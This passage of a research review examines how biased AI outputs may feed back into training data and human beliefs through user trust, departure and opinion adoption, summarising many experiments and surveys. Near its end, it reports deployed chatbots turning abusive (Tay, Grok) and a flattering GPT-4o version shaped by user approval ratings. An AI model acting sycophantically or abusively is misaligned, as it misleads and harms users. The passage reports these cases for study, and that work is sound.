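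The result is important because Stable Diffusion is known to produce skewed images. The original photographs may already have been about as skewed as the generated images that replaced them, in which case the replacement would barely change the average bias. Each generated image also replaced a particular photograph, which may have kept the mix of scenes close to the original. Images that users generate from short prompts are not matched to photographs in this way.

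Chen and colleagues varied the share of generated images but not the number of training rounds, so their experiment could miss a bias that builds up slowly. It should still detect an effect like the one in the biography experiment, where most of the average increase came in the first round.

The type of training also matters. When Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced ordinary fine-tuning with preference training (DPO), political slant did not grow. The right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% with incremental training and to 62.5% with retraining. The researchers ranked the answers only by fluency, not political balance. The test was preliminary and covered three generations, but commercial developers rely heavily on this kind of training.

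The same researchers trained models on easy mathematics problems from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads, treating the easy problems as the advantaged group. Over five generations, the difference in accuracy between the two groups fell because the models got worse at mathematics overall so, as in the few-shot biographies, equal results did not mean a better model.

Taori and Hashimoto found that toxicity did not grow over about 12 rounds of training. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on 20,000 sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, then added 1,000 human and 4,000 model-written completions in each round. An automatic classifier marked 23% of the human completions as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the most likely words, the model's rate was still 14.5% at the end. With beam search, it fell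 to 11.5%.

In the introduction to their paper, they say that toxicity amplifies. They count any movement away from the human level as amplification, and the beam-search model's toxicity fell further below that level. Proponents of the feedback loop fear a rise in toxicity, not a fall. Beam search also made the text more repetitive, with the average number of quotation marks in a completion rising from 2.5 to 5.7. A developer could therefore see toxicity improve while the writing got worse.

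The starting data in this experiment were unusually toxic, and the model had no post-training against toxicity. With cleaner data, the initial model might exceed the human rate of toxicity, and the trend might reverse. Still, the result does not support the idea that training on model outputs makes later models more toxic.

### What the experiments have in common

The table gives the main result of each experiment. The share of model-made data refers to the new material in each round.

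| Experiment | Model and data | Rounds | Model-made share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 27,752 biographies | 5 | About 52% or 100% | Gender gap rose from 13.2 to between 13.5 and 19.4 points |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, 1,518 news articles | 10 | 100% | Right-leaning share rose from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6% |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 news articles | 3 | 100% | Right-leaning share rose from 55.9% to 64.9% or 71.4% |
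| Taori and Hashimoto, gender | Image labeller, 50,000 photographs | 16 | 50% or 80% | "Woman" labels rose from about 90% to 95% or 97% |
| Taori and Hashimoto, toxicity | GPT-2, 20,000 sentences | About 12 | 80% | Toxic share stayed at 14.5% or fell to 11.5% |
| Wyllie and colleagues | Image generators, two sets of faces | 5–10 | 100% | Smaller group vanished in one set, balance survived in the other |
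| He, Xiang and colleagues | GPT-2, 216,307 radiology reports | 4 | 100% | Three rare findings fell to 0% of sampled reports |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion images, two photograph collections | One generation of images | Varied | No consistent increase in bias |

In all the chains, models produced at least half of the new data, whereas only about 24% of web pages contain AI text. The language models had about 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, and most trained several times over on a small, narrow dataset. Such training can change a model much more than the same text would if it were scattered through trillions of tokens. The measured effects are therefore probably larger than those of one generation of ordinary web contamination.

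The main chains also used little or no filtering between rounds. Filters catch gibberish more reliably than fluent text, so they could prevent the visible collapse without preventing the increase in bias.

None of the repeated-training chains involved real users. When the experiments simulated users, the researchers decided in advance how they would react, either by reducing a group's prompts on a fixed schedule or by tying the group's share of the data to a classifier's predictions. Finding out whether people actually leave when a model treats them badly requires studies of real users.

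## Do biased or toxic outputs make users trust a system less?

Biased answers can make people trust a system less, but this effect appears mainly among people the bias disadvantages, and many users never notice the bias. Most of the evidence consists of trust ratings and stated intentions to use a system, which may differ from what people do.

### Experiments with biased answers

In *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*, Petzel and Sowerby (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in which participants viewed ChatGPT exchanges that were either unbiased or contained salary disparities by race or gender. Black Americans and women rated language models as more trustworthy after the unbiased exchanges than after the biased ones, and their higher trust accounted for a stronger intention to use the models.

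White Americans, by contrast, were more likely to use the models when the prejudiced answers matched their own implicit racial biases (associations they may hold without endorsing). Men's intentions to use the models followed a similar pattern for gender. Biased answers could therefore drive away some of the people they disadvantage and attract others who share the bias. This might change the mix of users while barely changing the total number.

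These experiments made the bias easy to see. Participants had to see the salary figures for both groups to notice a disparity, whereas a real applicant sees only her own, as Born and colleagues noted in their salary audit. The results therefore show what happens once people see a bias, but provide little evidence of how often they see one.

*Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a less obvious bias. In August 2024, 437 US adults read an essay about generative AI. For some of them, the essay warned about gender bias. They then picked two of six occupations, such as surgeon and engineer, and used a mock image generator to draw four pictures of each. Some participants got only men, while others got two men and two women.

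On average, the all-male pictures lowered trust in generative AI by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true average fall is unlikely to exceed about 0.24 points. Trust was already low, at 2.08, which limited how far it could fall.

The effect depended on whether the essay had warned of bias and on how strongly participants thought the people around them approved of generative AI. The table shows the estimated change in trust from seeing only men.

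| Approval of AI in the participant's circle | Essay without a warning | Essay with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1) | +0.36 | −0.49 |
| Middle (3) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Highest (5) | −0.45 | +0.33 |

Only the fall of 0.45 was statistically significant, although the fall of 0.49 came close. Guo and colleagues suggest that nothing had prepared people in enthusiastic circles for the skewed pictures if they had read no warning, so their own experience stood out. When the essay warned them, the warning conflicted with their friends' enthusiasm, and the pictures no longer had a clear effect. In sceptical circles, the warning and the pictures were consistent with each other.

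This pattern needs replication. The researchers had predicted that a warning would deepen the loss of trust in general, but it did not, and they had raised the three-way combination only as an open question. The large effects also occur at the extremes of the scale. Participants rated their circle's approval at 3.06 on average, and at that level the pictures made almost no difference with or without a warning.

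Even among people who had not been warned and whose social circles were the most enthusiastic, the estimated indirect effect on intention to use AI was a fall of about 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.24 to a very slight rise. The study measured trust and intention in the same questionnaire, so it can't rule out that people who planned to use AI reported more trust for that reason.

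### Users have to notice the bias first

A user has to recognise a bias before it can count against the system. As a rough approximation,

average fall in trust = share of users who notice × fall among those who notice.

If one user in ten noticed that all the surgeons were men, and trust fell by 0.45 points among those users, the average would fall by 0.045 points. An experiment with 437 people is too small to detect that drop.

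People find bias hard to detect even when they are looking for it. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations, mostly about topics from their everyday use, and frequently failed to find the problems they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

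*Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the research, reports that many participants treated a session of trick questions as their own audit of the chatbot. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and took a professional tone, fast replies and source citations as signs of reliability. But a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still give men and women different career advice.

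Spending time with a fluent and helpful chatbot, rather than the failed search, might have produced the rise in trust. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes this as a halo effect, in which people infer from one good quality, such as politeness, that a system is also accurate. On either explanation, a few biased answers would have to outweigh the good impression made by all the other answers to lower trust.

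In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) studied whether people can spot bias in training data. Across three experiments, they showed 769 participants a prototype system that classified facial expressions, along with pictures from its training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, the training data lacked some racial groups, for instance by including only white faces. The third combined these designs with their opposites and recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

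According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice it, but often only when the unhappy faces were of Black people. Participants of any background became much more suspicious when the system made visible mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly.

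Most chatbot users never see the training data, so the finding about performance matters more for them. Users can easily tell when a system misreads a face because they can see the face, but they usually have no similar way to check advice for bias. When Hofmann and colleagues had language models match people to jobs, the models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Someone who received such a suggestion would see an ordinary, polite recommendation.

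Trust can make a bias harder to recognise, even for members of the group it concerns. In two preregistered experiments with 2,065 US adults, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) found that conservative women judged an unsupported sexist stereotype to be more accurate when the chatbot that produced it had lifelike features, partly because the lifelike chatbot seemed more trustworthy. Liberal women and conservative men did not show this effect. The studies by Petzel and Sowerby and by Chen, Jang and Sundar both suggest that the people a bias harms are the most likely to react to it, but this finding is an exception.

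Noticing a bias does not always destroy trust. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT's answers to prompts that mentioned a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just a person. The non-binary and transgender participants pointed out condescending and stereotyped answers. The men had fewer concerns and reported higher trust overall, but the non-binary participants still had comparatively high trust in the system's performance. Someone could find a chatbot condescending and still rely on it to fix a spreadsheet. Each group had only eight or nine people, so the differences between groups are only suggestive.

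Bias can reduce trust without anyone recognising it, by making the service worse for some people. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (Talukdar and Salmani, 2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-3 in which users with minority opinions or less formal education often reported worse experiences. These users may conclude that the chatbot is bad and stop using it, without learning that it treats others better. A voice assistant that mishears non-native speakers would lose users in the same way. Bias in the quality of service may therefore threaten trust more than biased portrayals of people, which can appear in otherwise helpful answers.

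Pointing out the bias can also frustrate users. Penn State describes a tool that coached people to write more inclusive prompts for an image generator. The coaching made them more aware of algorithmic bias, but they found the system less helpful and more frustrating than uncoached people did, and some resented what felt like a reprimand. If users like a system less after such a warning, the warning may be as much a cause as the bias.

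### Severity, timing and overt harm

Users respond differently to different kinds of errors. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online workers three short chats in which a user named Alice catches a chatbot's mistake. In one, Alice says she likes problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. In another, it cites an article that does not exist, and in the third, it gets a reservation time wrong. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies.

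Participants generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong. After the biased career advice, however, they favoured those that acknowledged Alice's feelings. They regarded the invented citation as serious but had no clear favourite among the apologies for it. This suggests that people see a biased answer partly as a personal slight, and that correcting it may not be enough to restore trust. The experiment did not measure how much each error reduced trust, and since Alice spots every mistake herself, it did not test whether users notice errors.

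The severity of a bias probably matters too. Participants in the hiring experiment by Marin-Llobet and colleagues resisted only extreme bias, so users may lose less trust in a moderately biased system.

The timing of errors may also matter. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports a small pilot study in which people did computer security tasks with a chatbot that sometimes gave bad advice. One participant, who received poor directions and then wrong advice about passwords, described their trust as "shattered" and stopped believing the chatbot. Another thought the advice was good on the first two tasks and faulted it only on the third. In another case, a participant doubted the advice but followed it anyway.

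These are individual cases, and the errors did not involve social bias. If the pattern is general, though, a biased answer would damage trust most in a new user's first few conversations. Someone who has had months of useful answers would be more likely to dismiss it as an exception.

A chatbot can also limit the loss of trust by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew made an error, and then Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected it. All three corrections changed participants' beliefs equally well, but only self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. Even then, some participants trusted Drew slightly less than before. Self-correction is less likely to help with subtle bias, because users who don't notice the bias won't ask for a correction.

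Overtly toxic answers should reduce trust more than subtle bias does, because users can recognise them more easily. There is little evidence for this, partly because such answers have become less common. *SDARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to stigma in conversation, notes that newer models suppress overtly harmful outputs, but that stigmatising language can be polite, indirect and free of profanity.

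Some users also enjoy offensive output. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined how online communities reacted to harmful responses from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Many of the most serious cases drew jokes, memes or enthusiasm. Humour and entertainment was the most prominent theme, making up over 25% of the topics in the replies. The sample is skewed, since people disgusted by the chatbots had probably left or never joined. Members were also reacting to output that others had shared, and someone insulted over their own race or religion might respond very differently.

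None of these studies compared how toxic and subtly biased answers affect similar users' trust. A toxic answer plausibly reduces trust more than a subtly biased one, but subtle bias could still reduce trust more in total if it is far more common.

### Trust and use in surveys

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many people know about AI bias and that people often use AI despite distrusting it. They provide much weaker evidence that knowing about bias causes the distrust.

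Talukdar and Salmani surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university in early 2026. While 89% agreed that AI can be biased, only 19% trusted it with ethical decisions and 16.3% were comfortable with its use in hiring. Average agreement was 76.7% across three statements about awareness and 19.5% across four about trust and comfort. The researchers called this difference of 57.2 percentage points an awareness–trust gap.

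That gap compares agreement with different statements, so it does not show that awareness reduces trust. It would be just as large if the students who knew most about bias trusted AI most. Students might also object to AI in hiring because they want a person to be accountable for the decision. The sample was also 71% male, a limitation in a study of gender bias.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found in an Italian survey that AI users were about a third of a standard deviation more aware than non-users that language technologies can reproduce stereotypes. Users may have had more opportunities to see biased answers, but their awareness had not stopped them from using the systems.

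In the same survey, 334 people responded when asked to describe errors and stereotyped outputs they had encountered. Factual mistakes and fabrications were the most common complaint, while 55 people, or 16%, described gender and racial bias. Another 24 reported linguistic biases, such as translations that defaulted to masculine forms. Fewer people might have raised bias if the question hadn't mentioned stereotypes. The complaints also don't necessarily show a loss of trust, since people can complain about a tool they still trust.

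Experience with AI may affect opinions more than knowledge of its flaws does. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes a March 2025 YouGov survey of 1,061 people, in which whether people used generative AI was the factor most strongly linked to their views of it. A single survey can't show whether using AI makes people more favourable or favourable people are more willing to try it.

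*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on how perceived bias, trust and use are related. Of 4,641 respondents in seven countries, 1,343 used language models for emotional support, with the share ranging from 20.2% in France to 59.0% in the United Kingdom. The researchers estimated how strongly these users' perceptions of the system were associated with how often they reported using it.

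Their model links perceived bias to use along two paths, one through trust and one through perceived benefits, such as support at any hour. Each coefficient is the change in one variable, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in another. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives that path's contribution to the association between perceived bias and use.

| Path | Bias to middle step | Middle step to use | Product |
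|---|---|---|---|
| Through trust | −0.111 | 0.348 | −0.039 |
| Through perceived benefits | −0.297 | 0.476 | −0.141 |
| Total | | | −0.180 |

Users who saw more bias used the system somewhat less, mainly because they found it less useful. Perceived benefits account for nearly four fifths of this association. The proposed feedback loop, in which bias reduces trust and lower trust reduces use, covers only the smaller of the two paths. Privacy had a far stronger link to trust than bias did, with a coefficient of 0.486. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, trust did not predict use at all, and practical benefits mattered instead.

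Perceived bias in this survey is broader than social bias. It includes prejudiced assumptions about a user's background, pushing a single view of well-being, and failing to admit limitations. So some of the effect on perceived benefits may come from advice that was one-sided or unhelpful for users of any background.

This survey was taken at one time, so it can't establish which perception came first. A person who dislikes a chatbot for other reasons may be quicker to call it biased, and a person who uses it often may come to trust it. The estimated strength of each link depends on the direction assumed in the statistical model. To test the direction, researchers would have to vary the bias at random, as in the experiments, or follow the same users over time.

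Torkestani and Mansouri argue that perceived risk now predicts trust better than competence does, but their only evidence is the meta-analysis that cannot be traced. In any case, perceived risk would include privacy, errors and job losses as well as bias.

Stated trust may also be a poor guide to how much people rely on a system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that flatter their users, and found that the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot without weakening its effect on them. Amat-Lefort and colleagues measured how often people used AI, which is closer to behaviour, but they analysed only current users, so their results exclude anyone who had already given up on a chatbot because of its bias.

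## How do trust and distrust change later training data?

Users who trust a biased system may adopt its bias and repeat it in text that a later model learns from. If users distrust the system, they may leave and stop providing corrective feedback. The evidence that people adopt bias is much stronger than the evidence that departing users make a system worse, though most experiments measured adoption only within a single session. Distrust can also limit the feedback loop, because people who distrust a system use it less and copy less from it.

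### When badly served users leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) describes how systems that learn from their own users, such as speech recognisers, could become less accurate for small groups over time. Developers usually train these systems to minimise average error. A small group has little effect on the average, so the system tends to serve it worse. Some members of the group then stop using the system, so the group supplies less data for the next round of training and its error rises further.

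In their model, a group's users in each period are those who stayed plus those who have just arrived:

users next period = users now × retention + new users.

Retention falls as the group's error rises. If it stays constant, the group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals:

users = new users / (1 − retention).

Suppose one group gains 45 new users each period and keeps 95% of its existing users, while another gains 5 and keeps 80%. The groups settle at 45/0.05 = 900 users and 5/0.20 = 25 users. The smaller group is 10% of arrivals but only 2.7% of users. The table shows how the smaller group's size depends on its retention if the larger group stays at 900.

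| Retention in the smaller group | Users in the smaller group | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 70% | 17 | 1.8% |
| 0% | 5 | 0.6% |

A fall in retention from 95% to 90% halves the smaller group, so even a slight difference in service can matter when most users are loyal. In the full model, the group would keep moving down the table, because its shrinking share raises its error and lowers its retention again. However, it would not fall below five users, because five newcomers would arrive even if everyone in the group left after one period.

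Groups that start out equal can also become unequal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a system must give every user the same number, but half want −1 and half want 1. A user whose squared error is *x* stays with probability *e*^(−*x*). The best compromise is 0, which gives everyone a squared error of 1, so 37% of users stay.

Now suppose that chance gives one group 51% of the users. The number that minimises the average error moves to 0.02, so the larger group's error falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04. Retention becomes 38.3% for the larger group and 35.3% for the smaller. If equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the larger group's lead grows from 2 percentage points to 2.2. Each round multiplies a small lead by about 1.10, so the loop gain is above 1 and the system eventually serves only one group.

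The result depends on how sensitive users are to error. If they were twice as sensitive, only 14% would stay at the compromise, and the lead would shrink to 0.68 times its size each round because newcomers would restore the balance faster than departures upset it.

It also depends on a conflict between the groups. The balance breaks when improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, which is unavoidable when the system gives everyone the same number. A large language model can learn several dialects and answer each user differently, so a small group may still supply enough examples. If the group provided 2.7% of a million ratings, the developer would have 27,000 ratings from it. The conflict is probably sharper when a developer uses everyone's votes to train a single default style of answer.

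Hashimoto and colleagues built simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African American English and Standard American English. To estimate retention, they had 1,000 crowd workers retype ten tweets each and say whether they would keep using the system. In the simulation based on these answers, retention for African American English was about 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that protects small groups. By the formula above, that difference would double the group's eventual size.

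The researchers assigned a dialect to each worker, so many of the workers may not have spoken it themselves. They also simulated all the later rounds, and people who say they would keep using a system may not. The workers' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, so average prediction error was an imperfect measure of what would make them stay.

### Why fairness rules may not keep users

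Fairness rules do not always stop a group from shrinking. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) tested several common rules on systems that accept everyone whose score is above a threshold. Once a group's share began to fall, it kept falling, whether the rule required the same threshold for both groups, equal acceptance rates or equal false-positive rates. In some simulations, the group with more newcomers still ended up as a small minority.

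These rules fail because they don't equalise what makes people leave. Two groups can have the same false-positive rate while one gets more errors overall. If errors drive people away, that group still has lower retention. Equalising the average error solved the problem in this case because it also equalised retention. In the example with 900 and 25 users, equal retention would return the smaller group to 10% of users.

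Equal error would not help if people left for another reason, such as rejection by a lender or employer, so a developer has to know why users leave before choosing a rule. For chatbots, the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggests that usefulness matters more than trust. A rule that removed insulting stereotypes might therefore not keep users who still got less helpful advice.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the decline can accelerate when a system changes the mix of people within each group, for example because those it serves worst leave first. Their proof assumes the mix changes slowly. They also tested the theory on real income records, but had to simulate departures because the records contain none.

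### Do real users withdraw their data?

Voice assistants are the usual real-life example of this loop. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that Amazon's Alexa and Google Home understood nonnative speakers less well than native ones, and Hashimoto and colleagues cite high error rates for minority accents. These sources support the claim of unequal service. Both papers then assume that these speakers stop using the assistants, but someone whom every assistant mishears may keep the one they have because no competitor is better.

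Users can also keep using a system but withhold feedback, by never rating answers or by opting out of training where the company allows it. This increases bias only if they would have rated answers differently from the users who do give feedback. The direction of that bias is not obvious, since an offended user may be more likely than a satisfied one to press the thumbs-down button. A developer could investigate this by comparing ratings, opt-outs and departures across groups before and after a change that affects only some of the groups.

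Even if many users from a group leave, losing their data may do little to make a model more biased against that group. In the simulation by Wang, Cai and colleagues, reducing the share of left-leaning prompts added little to the political slant.

Many website owners now block AI crawlers, and programmers post far fewer questions on the forum Stack Overflow than they did before ChatGPT. Both trends reduce the human text available for training, but neither is clear evidence that bias drives people away, though people often cite them as signs of distrust. A publisher may block crawlers because AI companies use its work without consent or payment, and it would object to a perfectly fair model for the same reason. The evidence would be stronger if sites whose readers a model treats badly blocked crawlers more often than otherwise similar sites.

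Much of the fall in questions on Stack Overflow probably comes from programmers who trust a chatbot enough to ask it instead. This still affects training data, because the open web loses some human writing while the chatbot's developer gains a private record of the questions. Whether later data becomes more biased depends on what the missing posts would have contained.

### When people adopt a system's bias

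The clearest evidence that people learn bias from AI comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65.3% of the time.

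The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. The random labels had no other pattern to learn, so the best strategy was always to choose the more common answer.

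New participants then judged faces and saw the classifier's answer after each of their own. Before this, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% during the interaction and 61.4% in the last of its six blocks. These were the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying each answer.

Glickman and Sharot also varied where the advice came from and what participants believed about it. The table shows the rise in "more sad" answers and how often participants changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

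| Source of the advice | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points | 11.3% |

The rise of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. Participants deferred far more often to advice they believed came from an AI, whether or not it did. This suggests that trust in AI helps transmit its bias. The AI's answers also contributed, because they were more biased than the human ones.

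People adopted less of the bias in another task. Participants worked with an algorithm to estimate what percentage of moving dots travelled to the right, and the algorithm overestimated it by about 25 points. Their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and reached 5.0 in a longer follow-up. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people can also learn better judgement from an AI.

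The experiment closest to everyday generative AI used pictures from Stable Diffusion. When asked for a financial manager, Stable Diffusion showed a white man in 85% of its pictures. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and chose again. The share of choices that were white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it changed from 28.4% to 27.3%. The generated pictures therefore moved people's choices about a tenth of the way towards the generator's 85%.

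Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects lasted. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people kept making an AI's errors after its advice stopped. Participants classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, which had fairly similar numbers of dark and light cells.

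In an experiment with 199 people, participants with AI advice misclassified 35% of these difficult samples, while those without it misclassified 6%. After the researchers removed the advice, the rates were 18% and 5%, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. In another experiment, the error rate of people who lost the AI's advice fell only from 37% to 33%. They also tended to apply the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

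People could recognise that an AI made mistakes and still adopt them. In the experiment where the effect hardly faded, 81% of participants noticed errors in the advice. Even after practising without the AI, people made errors on 37% of the difficult samples once the advice began. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but they tested it later in the same session. The task also involved counting colours, which people may treat differently from judgements about race or gender.

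### From adopted opinions to new text

A user's changed opinion affects a language model only if it changes data the model later learns from. Studies of writing assistants come closest to showing this. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions the writers later gave in a survey. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people who used the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's position.

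*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 2,582 people in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing while an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of it. Their later opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list shifted opinions less.

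The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which covered the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of participants given the assistant again moved towards its position, while the control group's did not change. About three-quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

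About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that people using an opinionated assistant shift from searching their memory for ideas to judging and developing the ones it suggests. They may type every word themselves and still adopt the assistant's framing of a subject. An AI-text detector would probably classify their text as human-written, so surveys of AI text on the web would miss this influence.

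Human writing also becomes a less reliable counterweight to bias. The limit on bias amplification that Taori and Hashimoto proved assumes that new human examples stay at their original level of bias. Suppose instead that AI text makes up a share *s* of new text, and that human writers take on a fraction *c* of any rise in the models' bias. The part of the rise that reaches the next dataset is then

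*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

With *s* at 24% and *c* at 10%, this is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.10 ≈ 0.32, so adoption by people adds about a third to the 0.24 that comes from AI text alone. The 10% comes from the Stable Diffusion experiment and is only an illustration. Its participants answered a narrow question right after seeing dozens of similar pictures, whereas most people who write for the web have more varied influences. Adoption would reduce bias if the models were less biased than the writers.

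Someone who publishes a post immediately after writing it with an assistant can pass on the bias even if their opinion returns to normal the next day. But the change in opinion has to last if it is to bias text they write later without the assistant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, notes that implicit biases are hard to change beyond the short term, while weaker attitudes are easier to change. A brief encounter with an AI may therefore change a person's view of fracking for longer than it changes their prejudices about race.

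### Distrust as a balancing loop

If people notice a bias and become warier, they adopt less of it, and the loop weakens. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this response with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the opposing party. In a three-round conversation, GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade all the participants of the view most academic economists hold.

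Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. The warning also slightly lowered trust in AI and made people less willing to use it again for such conversations.

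However, most of the persuasive effect remained, and warned participants stayed in the conversation, writing more and arguing more. A distrustful user who stays and argues gives the developer objections that would be lost if the user left. Distrust also had a drawback in this experiment, because the AI was trying to correct errors. People who distrust a system may reject its accurate answers along with its biased ones.

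Warnings have had mixed results elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students did the tissue task with the same kind of biased advice. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the difficult samples, compared with 29% for those given no information. After the advice stopped, the rates were 7% and 19%, but that difference could have been due to chance. A general warning reduced adoption in a second experiment. In a third, warned participants still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

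By contrast, in the study of writing assistants by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in opinion. One likely reason is that a wary person can check a tissue sample by looking at the cells, but has no similar way to check an argument about the death penalty. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning gave participants a partisan reason to resist. Warnings that a system may be biased seem to help most when people can verify its answers or already want to reject them.

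This balancing loop may also depend on how strong the bias is. If people generally resist only extreme bias, as in the hiring experiments described by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, distrust would limit how extreme bias becomes but do little to stop moderate bias from spreading.

Distrust also reduces the number of outputs that people produce and publish. Suppose it cuts use by 20%, and the remaining users adopt 28% less of the bias. Total adoption then falls to 0.80 × 0.72, or about 58% of its former level. If adoption originally contributed 0.10 to the loop gain, it would now contribute about 0.058.

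The loss of corrective ratings would have to add more than 0.042 to the gain to outweigh this benefit. That seems unlikely for a model that learns mostly from the web, where people who leave a chatbot can still publish their own writing. It is more plausible for a product whose developer relies heavily on users' votes, especially if the users who stay share the bias, as Petzel and Sowerby's experiments suggest some would.

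## Has the whole loop been observed, and how strong is it?

None of the best-documented incidents shows bias passing through all four links and coming back stronger. Several show two or more links operating in a deployed system, though mostly for faults other than social bias. Estimating the strength of the whole loop therefore means combining rough estimates of its parts.

Five cases come closest to showing the whole loop. Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned abusive in 2016, and xAI's chatbot Grok did the same in July 2025. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and a year later it explained why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. In the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, machine translation produced articles that no Greenlander could understand.

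| Case | Training data to outputs | Outputs to later data | Outputs to trust | Trust to later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Unclear, as it may only have repeated users | Not seen | Not measured | Not seen |
| Grok | Not seen, as xAI blamed its instructions | Seen only in web search results | Complaints, but no measure of trust | xAI said complaints helped |
| GPT-4o | Seen for user ratings | Not seen | Test users approved | Seen for approval, not distrust |
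| Goblins | Seen | Seen | Complaints, but no measure of trust | Complaints helped prompt a fix |
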